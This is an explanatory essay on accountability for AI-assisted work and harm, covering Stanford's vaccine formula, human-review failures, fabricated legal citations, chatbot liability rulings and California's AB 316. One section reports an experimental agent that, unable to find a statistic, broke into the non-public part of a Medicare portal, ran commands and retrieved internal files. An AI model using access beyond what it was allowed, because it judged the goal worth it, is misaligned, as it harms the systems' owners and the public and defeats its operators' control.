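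| Marco Buscaglia | Probably, since looking up a title takes moments | Yes | Yes | Yes, he had been a newspaper editor | Yes |

The same questions apply to people further from the machine, who often had more control than the worker did. The editors at King Features could have looked up the books as easily as Buscaglia could. Uber's managers had about five months to put a second person back in the car, recordings that showed what their drivers were doing, and the authority to change the rules. They lacked skill in managing safety. The NTSB found that the self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and that the head of operations, who did the job instead, had no experience in safety management. That does not excuse the company, because it could have hired someone with that experience.

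## Who answers for AI-assisted work inside an organisation?

Managers can blame a bad decision on the software instead of on a worker. This is easy in a large organisation, where different departments may set up a system, approve its results and announce them. Outsiders hear what the system did but often never learn who instructed it to do that.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford's leaders blamed an algorithm for a vaccine plan that gave residents (doctors in training) only seven of the first 5,000 doses. One director, Tim Morrison, told protesters the algorithm "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020).

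The algorithm was a short formula that people had written. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) describes a slide showing that the formula gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, based on age, the prevalence of COVID-19 and state health guidelines. Higher scores meant earlier vaccination. The formula favoured people over 65 and under 25, and few residents are in either group. Residents also had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation because they rotate between units, according to an email described in Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020).

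Stanford's vaccine distribution software only did arithmetic with its leaders' own priorities and used no machine learning. In Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021), the journalist Karen Hao says that researchers argued about whether to call it an algorithm. Stanford's leaders therefore could not claim that the software had learned something unexpected.

Talk of "the algorithm" at Stanford hid several human decisions. Somebody had to choose between preventing deaths and preventing infections, and the formula seems to have favoured preventing deaths (Ross and Brodwin, 2020, *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*). That aim is defensible, since the virus killed older people far more often. But the formula also seems to have ignored who was meeting infected patients, so a 68-year-old clinician who saw every patient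 by video could score highly.

Nobody seems to have tested the formula properly either. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have asked staff to enter their job, age and level of training as a test. Leaders could also have found the problem by counting the residents on the list. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that most residents were within the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders had not noticed that almost none were within the first 5,000.

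The most serious accusation came from the residents' council, which wrote that somebody had identified the error on a Tuesday and that leaders then decided not to revise the plan before releasing it. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to tell The Stanford Daily whether leaders had known. He said that lists meant for review had been published as final, and that corrections began on Thursday morning. If the council was right, the formula explains how the bad list came about but not why the hospital went ahead with it.

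After the protest, Stanford's leaders wrote to staff that they took "complete responsibility" and should have acted faster. But NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) reports that Stanford did not answer NPR's request to explain the process. An organisation can accept responsibility in general without accounting for any particular decision. A neurology resident was more specific, telling NPR that people had reviewed the results several times and that "the ones who ultimately approved the decisions are responsible".

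### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

OpenAI had a better reason than Stanford to point to its software, because its agent chose its own method. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an experimental agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent had difficulty finding the figure and discovered a way into the non-public part of the service, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

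Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. At least 29 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed after OpenAI knew, and the agent's behaviour cannot explain that part of the delay.

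On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry, saying, "Our models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not directed to" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). This claim of delegation appears to be true, but its grammar also casts the models as the wrongdoer. Freire, Nahon and colleagues argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that active verbs, as in "ChatGPT says", can lead readers to see an AI system as acting intentionally. Kwon could have begun just as truthfully with "We ran a model that", which would have made OpenAI the subject of the sentence.

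OpenAI's wider public account did mention several human decisions, though some only by implication.

| Human decision | How it appears in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Giving the model research tasks | Described, with the purpose of the training |
| Running it without the full safeguards of public products | Stated as a fact about the model |
| Letting it reach the live internet | Implied, because OpenAI has since blocked live access |
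| Monitoring it too loosely to notice the breach in June | Implied, because OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted staff |
| Waiting to tell Australia | Explained and admitted to be wrong |

OpenAI wrote that it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). That might justify a few days' delay, but the account it eventually gave still needed correcting. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, whereas the later statement relayed by Gibson lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

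The statement gives no name or post for any of the decisions in the table. Kwon did answer for them in person. He accepted that the response "was not good enough", Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Naming a junior engineer in public would probably have been unfair, and Kwon was senior enough to be a suitable person to question. But Australians still don't know who approved the model's internet access, or whether that person understood the risk.

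### Why human review misses errors

OpenAI promised that its monitoring would now call in staff for an urgent human review. Organisations often respond to questions about accountability by pointing to human review, as the American insurer UnitedHealth did after the families of dead patients sued it in 2023. The families alleged that a tool called nH Predict had denied care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth replied that human reviewers made all the decisions and that the tool was only a guide, according to Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*.

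The families also allege that 90% of the tool's denials were wrong. They base this on denials overturned on appeal, but fewer than 1% of patients appealed, so the rate for everyone else could be much lower. Even if human reviewers made all the decisions, the company still has to show that they could have decided differently from the tool.

Reviewers often have too little time to do so. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) found that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A simple matching program, not an AI system, had selected the claims. The doctors spent about 100 hours on them in total, while reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process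 sped up payment for routine care. Even so, a doctor's signature after 1.2 seconds identifies who approved a denial but is little evidence that the denial was right.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, and more time doesn't solve it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

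| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors. But automation bias does not account for every miss, because grading a mammogram involves judgement and the radiologists would have made some mistakes without any suggestion.

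Training in AI doesn't seem to stop people from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. They diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

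Reviewers can also adopt a system's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job applicants. Without AI advice, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. An employer who had a person review the system's recommendations would have had human approval for discriminatory decisions but little protection against them.

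Rewarding reviewers for accuracy may not make them better at catching AI errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Financial incentives had no consistent effect on performance. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. The stakes were low, and a professional who could lose a licence might respond more strongly to incentives. But organisations commonly make disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing, as the experiment did, by asking reviewers to justify only their disagreements.

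Some reviewers have no way to check a system's output. Suppose a housing officer can see that a system scored an applicant 62 out of 100, but cannot see the applicant's file or the reasons for the score. She can approve or reject the score, but either decision would be a guess, even if she had more time.

A second reviewer may add little if they assume that the first has already checked the work. Two people who each catch half of the errors will together catch three-quarters if they work independently, but they may still catch only half if the second relies on the first. This is roughly what happened with the summer reading list, when the Sun-Times assumed that King Features had edited it.

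AI companies add to this burden when they leave the checking to users. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) object that ChatGPT carries a small notice telling people to check important information but is otherwise designed to sound confident. They accept, however, that some users, such as lawyers, have a professional duty to check.

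### Invented citations in court

Lawyers should be among the best reviewers of AI-written text. A citation to a past case gives its name and location, so a lawyer can usually check that the case exists in a minute or two. Lawyers also know in advance who will answer for a mistake. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign each court filing. By submitting it, that person certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have a basis in law. The rule applies whether a partner, a trainee or a chatbot wrote the first draft.

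The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline over a knee injury, and his lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for helpful precedents, several of which it invented. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers could not find the invented cases, and when Judge P. Kevin Castel asked for copies, Schwartz and LoDuca submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up.

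Schwartz said he had thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine and hadn't realised it could invent cases. LoDuca said he had trusted Schwartz. These excuses were probably sincere, at least to begin with, since few lawyers had used ChatGPT when Schwartz did his research. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers had to ensure their filings were accurate. He fined the two men and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the fake cases after others questioned them. He indicated that an early confession would have made a considerable difference.

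A lawyer who signs a filing with invented citations isn't always punished. Later in 2023 a lawyer for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, filed three invented citations that Cohen had got from Google's chatbot Bard. Cohen said he had taken Bard for a "super-charged search engine". His lawyer assumed the cases came from another lawyer and didn't check them. The judge, Jesse Furman, called this embarrassing and negligent but imposed no sanctions, because he found no bad faith. The lawyer still had to explain himself publicly to someone who could have punished him, which is accountability in Bovens's sense.

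By 2025 ignorance was a much weaker excuse. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow added citations from ChatGPT to filings in an Alabama prison case, and two colleagues on the filings did not check them. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three and removed them from the case. She said that if fines and embarrassment worked as deterrents, there would not be so many cases to cite. She did not sanction the firm, which she thought had made reasonable efforts to prevent such mistakes.

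The growth in cases supports her point about deterrence. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI made up material, usually citations. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The database gained about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day after that.

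This doesn't prove that lawyers have become more careless, because far more of them now use AI, opponents and judges have learned to look for fake citations, and many of the cases involve people representing themselves. Charlotin's database includes some decisions where AI use was alleged without being confirmed, but it leaves out every invented citation that no court noticed.

Lawyers still need to check the output of specialised legal software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieved real documents before answering. At the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one faulty answer, if the errors were independent. Many of these errors are wrong descriptions of real cases, which take longer to catch than invented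 cases.

The signature rule has therefore done little to prevent false citations, but it has worked well for making someone answer for them, because a judge who finds one can see at once who signed the filing. At Stanford, by contrast, reporters could name the executives who apologised but not the person who chose the weights in the formula.

### Who can sign a scientific paper

Scientific journals rely on a similar idea when they refuse to list AI tools as authors. An author has to answer questions about the data, correct errors and face an investigation if someone alleges fraud. A journal can also ban a dishonest researcher, a penalty that would not work on a language model.

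Authorship assigns credit as well as responsibility, and in mathematics the two are starting to go to different parties. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November 2026. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

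Anthropic's practice may be the most candid about who found the proof, but it is the least useful to a reader with a complaint. Claude can answer questions about an argument, sometimes very well, but it cannot lose a job or a reputation over the answer. In practice the reader would have to hold Anthropic accountable, though they couldn't learn this from the author line. OpenAI's signature identifies a company that can issue a correction and suffer for a false claim, but it doesn't identify anyone who understands the proof. The company can also send a different spokesperson each time someone asks.

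The Leiden Declaration keeps a human name on the paper, but reserving credit for humans could encourage people to claim ideas that were not theirs. A mathematician who typed one question and received a complete proof has done little to earn the credit, yet might be able to check the proof and answer for it. It would be more accurate to state separately who or what found the result and which person vouches for it.

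This confusion does less harm in mathematics than in most fields, because readers don't need to trust an author to know that a proof checked by a computer program is correct. No similar program can establish that a biologist ran an experiment, so a biology paper needs someone who was there and can produce the notebooks.

### Why people hide AI use until something goes wrong

Employees who use AI face a dilemma about when to admit it. *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) explains why using AI can reduce the credit for good work but not the blame for bad work. Credit depends on skill and effort, whereas blame requires only that the person was careless or ill-intentioned. A student therefore deserves little credit for publishing a brilliant essay written by a chatbot, but can still be blamed for publishing a libellous one.

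Public opinion partly fits this argument. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, asked 1,802 people in Britain, China, Singapore and the United States to judge someone who had produced helpful or harmful text. Participants generally gave more credit to people who used a model trained on their own earlier writing than to those who used a standard model. The type of model mostly did not affect blame. British participants blamed people more for harmful text written with any language model than for harmful text written alone.

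But people who use AI don't always get the full blame. Observers in Leib and colleagues' experiment judged selfish choices more leniently when an AI system had recommended them. Taking advice differs from publishing a machine's text, so the asymmetry may hold more strongly for writing than for decisions.

Admitting to AI use can also make people seem less trustworthy. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in professors, managers, designers, investment funds and others. Participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in people who did not mention it. Trust fell by 16% for a professor who used it for grading and by 20% for a graphic designer. The effect was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, and it persisted when disclosure was compulsory.

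In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found across four experiments with 4,439 participants that observers thought employees who used AI were lazier and less competent than those who got other kinds of help. Employees expected to be judged this way. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task. It may shrink further as AI use becomes normal, since most of these data come from when using AI at work was less common.

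These penalties give employees a reason to keep quiet, and Maitra and colleagues cite a finding that nearly half of American workers hide their AI use to avoid judgement. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when somebody else exposes the use. Suppose disclosure would lower a client's trust in a consultant by 20 points and exposure would lower it by 40. The consultant would keep more trust on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure was above 50%. Exposure by detectors or colleagues is rarely that likely, especially if the consultant has edited the text.

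The same consultant may want to mention AI after a failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the consultant gets 10 points of credit for a good report if the client thinks they wrote it alone, and 6 if the client knows that AI helped. For a bad report, the consultant gets 10 points of blame if the client thinks they wrote it alone, and 8 if the client knows that AI helped. The consultant therefore does best by mentioning the AI only if the report turns out to be wrong. Someone who then says "the AI drafted it" may be telling the truth, but the client should ask whether they would have mentioned it if the report had been a success.

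### Named owners and compulsory disclosure

Compulsory disclosure can stop people from mentioning AI only when it suits them. If the consultant has to include a statement of how they used AI with the report, they can't save that information for an excuse. An employee who first mentions AI after a complaint has also broken the disclosure rule.

A rule that staff must disclose AI use will work badly if the firm penalises those who comply by thinking less of them. Managers can reduce this problem by disclosing their own use and asking everyone the same specific questions, because if half the staff avoid disclosing, disclosure by the rest will look like a confession. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that these measures would not remove the penalty entirely. It therefore makes sense to require disclosure where knowing that AI was used affects how someone should check the work, as with legal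 research or a medical summary, and not for every corrected sentence.

A general notice that "AI may have been used" gives the reader little help. A new court rule described by UNC Law Library is more useful because it requires lawyers to verify that the legal authorities cited in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers then know what to check before signing, and the rule applies equally to mistakes that people make without AI. It may also carry less stigma, because the lawyer is certifying a check rather than confessing to a shortcut.

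When each AI system has a named owner, the people involved in a failure can't all point to somebody else. Services Australia, the agency whose portal OpenAI's agent broke into, has made one of its general managers the accountable official for its own use of AI, with oversight of high-risk uses. This appointment would not have prevented the breach, because the agent belonged to OpenAI. But Australians with questions about the agency's AI systems know which official to ask, while those with questions about OpenAI's experimental model had to wait for the company to choose a spokesperson.

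A named owner risks becoming a moral crumple zone, someone who holds the title and takes the blame but has no power over the system. The credit–blame asymmetry makes the job even less attractive, because the owner may get most of the blame when the system fails and little credit when it works. Sensible people will refuse the job, or accept it and approve as little as possible. An organisation that wants good owners should let them delay or stop the system, give them enough staff to check it, and credit them when they find a fault.

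The organisation should also measure how well its checking works. A manager could plant 20 known errors among a month's AI-written reports and count how many the reviewers find. If they find nine, review misses about half of such errors, and the organisation can slow the work down or stop relying on review as a safeguard. The owner could also show that figure to anyone who asks whether the signature means the work was properly checked.

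These arrangements work best when the owner signs for a particular decision rather than for the technology in general. Stanford could have required someone to sign a statement that the first 5,000 doses would go to the right people. That person would have had a good reason to count the residents on the list.

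## Do courts and legislatures accept the defence that the AI did it?

Organisations can choose who takes responsibility for an AI system's work, but if nobody has and someone is hurt, a court may have to decide who pays. Judges have mostly refused to let defendants blame the AI, and a California statute has barred this defence since January 2026. Defendants can still make some similar arguments, such as that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do.

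### Why a court needs a person to hold liable

An AI system can't own money, and nobody can sue it. So even a judge who believes the software chose the harmful act must trace the harm to a person or company, or leave the victim with the loss. The mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment faced the same problem when they had to reassign the AI's share of the fault.

Lawyers have three main ways to trace the harm to a responsible person or company. Under *negligence*, people are liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented with reasonable care. Under *agency*, employers and others are liable for what people do on their behalf. Under *product liability*, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product, often even if it was careful.

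In the case of the clinic whose AI agent sent a man's test results to another patient, the man could argue that the office manager ignored a warning, that the clinic is responsible for her actions because she works there, and that the supplier sold defective software. He probably couldn't argue that the AI was the clinic's agent in the legal sense, because a legal agent has to be a person or a company. He wouldn't need that argument if the court treated the software as a tool the clinic was using.

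A defendant who says "the AI did it" may mean that the act was not theirs, or that they could not reasonably have prevented it. A court can reject the first claim and still accept that the defendant took every sensible precaution.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought return flights from Vancouver to Toronto and applied in time. Air Canada refused the refund, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

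In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the misleading answer from the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that relying on it cost them money. Rivers found all five. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, and $812.02 in total with interest and fees.

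Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers replied that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the submission remarkable. That wording is Rivers's paraphrase, though commentators often attribute it to the airline. The airline's own argument was odder, because it would also have freed Air Canada from liability for information from its human staff.

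The decision has little legal weight. The tribunal handles small claims and, as Business Law Today notes, is not a court. The law academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling low-level and its analysis of the problem superficial. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked and did not supply the contract terms it relied on. Rivers seems to have added up the ticket prices wrongly, which cost Moffatt $10.

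The chatbot was probably a fairly simple program, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released. The case illustrates well that a company can't deny responsibility for its own website, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if an AI system did something its owner couldn't have predicted.

### A cosmetic clinic's chatbot

A German company tested the defence more thoroughly. Aesthetify sells cosmetic treatments, and its managing directors are two doctors who appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. Neither had completed specialist training, and the chatbot also gave them two titles that do not exist. A consumer association sued to stop the false statements.

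According to the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the company argued that no human had decided what the chatbot would answer, because it worked autonomously from statistical probabilities. The company also argued that it could not have foreseen the error, because a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own texts, which did not contain the false titles. It added that customers know chatbots make mistakes.

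On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of these arguments. The judges held that a company acts through the technical tools it uses. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already taken this view of a program that assembled contracts without human involvement. The judges found that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot because it had set the limits of the chatbot's task and, after the complaint, easily added an instruction and a word filter that stopped the false answers. They also held that a chatbot is not a third party, so the company could not rely on the more lenient rules for people who fail to prevent someone else's wrongdoing.

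They added that the company would have lost even under those rules. People considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so a careful company would have checked the chatbot's answer to that question before launch.

The quick repair is weaker evidence than the judges suggest, because blocking a known error is easier than predicting it. Their point about the obvious question is stronger, because a few minutes of testing might have exposed the problem. The judges left open whether a company is also liable for false statements that a user provokes with slanted questions, and they allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with Moffatt's case and reports early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content.

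### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above its search results. In January 2026 someone searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of trapping customers in subscriptions and changing its name to avoid being traced. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

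A German search engine that merely lists other people's pages usually has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The regional court LG München I (2026) decided on 28 May, in case 26 O 869/26, that Google could not rely on this protection for its AI overviews because they were Google's own content. The AI had organised the material in its own way and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence its algorithms, and it could have compared the overview with the sources without contacting the websites' owners. The judges also pointed out that people need search engines to use the internet but can manage without AI summaries.

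Google replied that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges held that readers had no reason to check an answer that seemed complete, and that the feature would be much less useful if they had to. They also reasoned that the publisher could not sue the websites, because none of them had made the accusations, and that under Google's position, Google would have to remove a false statement only if it was obviously unlawful. That would have left a gap in the publisher's legal protection, so the judges treated Google as the speaker.

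The AI's involvement even counted against Google. Google had a speaker's duties, but when the judges weighed the publisher's reputation against freedom of expression, they gave the overview less protection because an algorithm had generated the opinion and it was nobody's actual conviction.

In this interim order, a court of first instance told Google to stop making most of the disputed statements. It awarded no damages, and the publisher did not have to prove that Google had been careless. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google said it would appeal. The publisher had complained to Google before suing, and the judges suggested that a duty to check might arise only after such a complaint. The ruling is therefore a weak guide to what Google owes people who have not complained.

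Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, groups the Munich and Hamm rulings with 2025 decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg and calls the pattern "convergence". But four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) reached a different conclusion in a case brought by a perfume company, which objected that a search engine's AI summaries listed cheap imitations of its brands. The judges held that the operator had not itself used the trademarks. In their view, users understand that the summaries are just a new format for search results, and their content depends on what others have published.

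The cases differ in that trademark liability depends on whether the operator used the brand in its own advertising, and the Berlin summaries seem to have accurately reported what websites said. But the two courts still disagree about whether an operator controls what its AI writes. The Hamm appeal may not resolve this, because it concerns a company's chatbot on its own website.

### California bars the defence

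California's legislature addressed the question directly in Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which added a three-clause section, 1714.46, to the California Civil Code.

Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. This definition covers chatbots and AI agents, but arguably not Stanford's vaccine formula, which only did arithmetic.

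Clause (b) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts notes that this includes everyone from the developer of the original model to the business that deploys the finished product, even if the business knows little about how it works. The clause also covers individuals, so in California it would apply to Ruth's use of her choir's email agent.

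Clause (c) preserves every other defence. Defendants can still present evidence about causation (whether the AI led to the harm), foreseeability, and the comparative fault of others (their share of the blame).

The bill originally had no clause (c). According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final text protects evidence on exactly those three subjects. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defence, and presented the bill as ruling it out in advance.

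A hypothetical case illustrates what the statute changes. A property company in Fresno uses an AI agent to sort tenants' repair requests. A tenant reports a smell of gas, the agent marks the request as routine, and an explosion the next day causes her $100,000 of harm.

Suppose the company knew that the agent had misfiled two gas reports the month before but kept using it. The tenant can prove that the company was careless and that an accident was foreseeable. The company can then argue only that the agent's decision broke the link between the company's carelessness and the explosion, as a stranger's deliberate crime sometimes can. If a judge accepted that, the company would pay nothing. Section 1714.46 bars this argument, so the company pays $100,000.

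Suppose the company had tested the agent on thousands of requests and set up a separate filter to send any message mentioning gas to a human, but a hacker disabled the filter through a flaw that nobody knew about. Clause (c) lets the company present all this evidence, so if the jury decides that the company took reasonable care, the tenant's negligence claim fails, just as it would without the statute.

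Most judges would probably have rejected the argument about the broken link anyway, so the statute may mainly save victims the cost of fighting it. Judges must also now draw a difficult line. A company can tell the jury that nobody could have expected what the agent did, but not that the agent is to blame instead of the company, and many of the same facts support both arguments.

AB 316 doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Ruth could still falsely claim that a carefully tested agent wrote the email insulting Tom, and argue that the email was unforeseeable. The statute also doesn't affect someone who claims that an impostor cloned their voice, because they deny using the AI at all.

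### Who pays when several parties are at fault

Defendants who can't blame the AI can still blame the company that made it. How much this reduces what they pay depends on how the law divides the damages between them. Suppose the tenant's $100,000 consists of $60,000 for medical costs and lost wages and $40,000 for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 70% of the fault to the property company and 30% to the AI agent's developer, which is bankrupt and pays nothing.

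Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the tenant can collect the full amount from either party, and whoever pays can try to recover the other's share. California uses joint and several liability for financial losses and several liability for pain and suffering.

| Rule | Property company pays | Tenant never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Several | $70,000 | $30,000 |
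| California's mixed rule | $88,000 | $12,000 |
| Joint and several | $100,000 | $0 |

Several liability gives the property company the most reason to blame the developer. Every percentage point of fault it shifts to the bankrupt developer saves it $1,000 and costs the tenant $1,000. Under joint and several liability, shifting fault saves the company nothing.

Colorado's new AI law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, sets out how developers and deployers share fault when someone sues for discrimination under other laws. It gives individuals no new right to sue, according to the General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The law covers technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as jobs, lending, insurance and health care. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI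 Regulation*.

Under Colorado's new law on automated decision making, courts will divide fault by each party's relative responsibility, and joint and several liability goes no further than existing law allows, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*. A developer isn't liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for", as quoted in Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law*. So an employer that used shift-scheduling software to decide whom to hire probably couldn't pass the blame to the developer.

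This gives developers a reason to describe the intended uses of their products narrowly. But the list includes marketing and advertising, so a developer whose salespeople recommended the software for hiring could not easily use the manual as a defence. The law also voids some contract terms that would make one party cover the other's liability for its own discrimination.

The European Union puts more of the burden on manufacturers. Its revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link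 if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can't escape liability just by saying that the AI changed after the sale. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was safe enough, and a manufacturer remains liable for later defects in software that it still controls. It can normally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

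The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or harm to reputation, so it would not have helped Moffatt or the Munich publisher. But if a defective AI agent caused an explosion in an EU country, an injured tenant could claim compensation from its developer without proving carelessness. In California, she would have to use the state's product liability law, which AB 316 doesn't change.

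### When a party says the evidence is fake

Someone who claims that a recording of them is fake does not need to argue about who is liable for an AI's acts. In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering a recording to first produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. This standard is easy to meet. A landlord with an abusive voicemail from a tenant can do so by testifying that she recognises his voice. The tenant can then tell the jury that somebody cloned his voice, and the jury decides whom to believe.

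The weakness of this rule is that the landlord would also recognise a good clone as the tenant's voice. The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), under which the tenant would first have to produce evidence that AI had fabricated the voicemail, such as phone records showing that he made no call. If he did, the landlord would have to persuade the judge that the recording was more likely than not genuine. This seems sensible, because a bare denial is such weak evidence, but it would not help an innocent tenant who had no such evidence.

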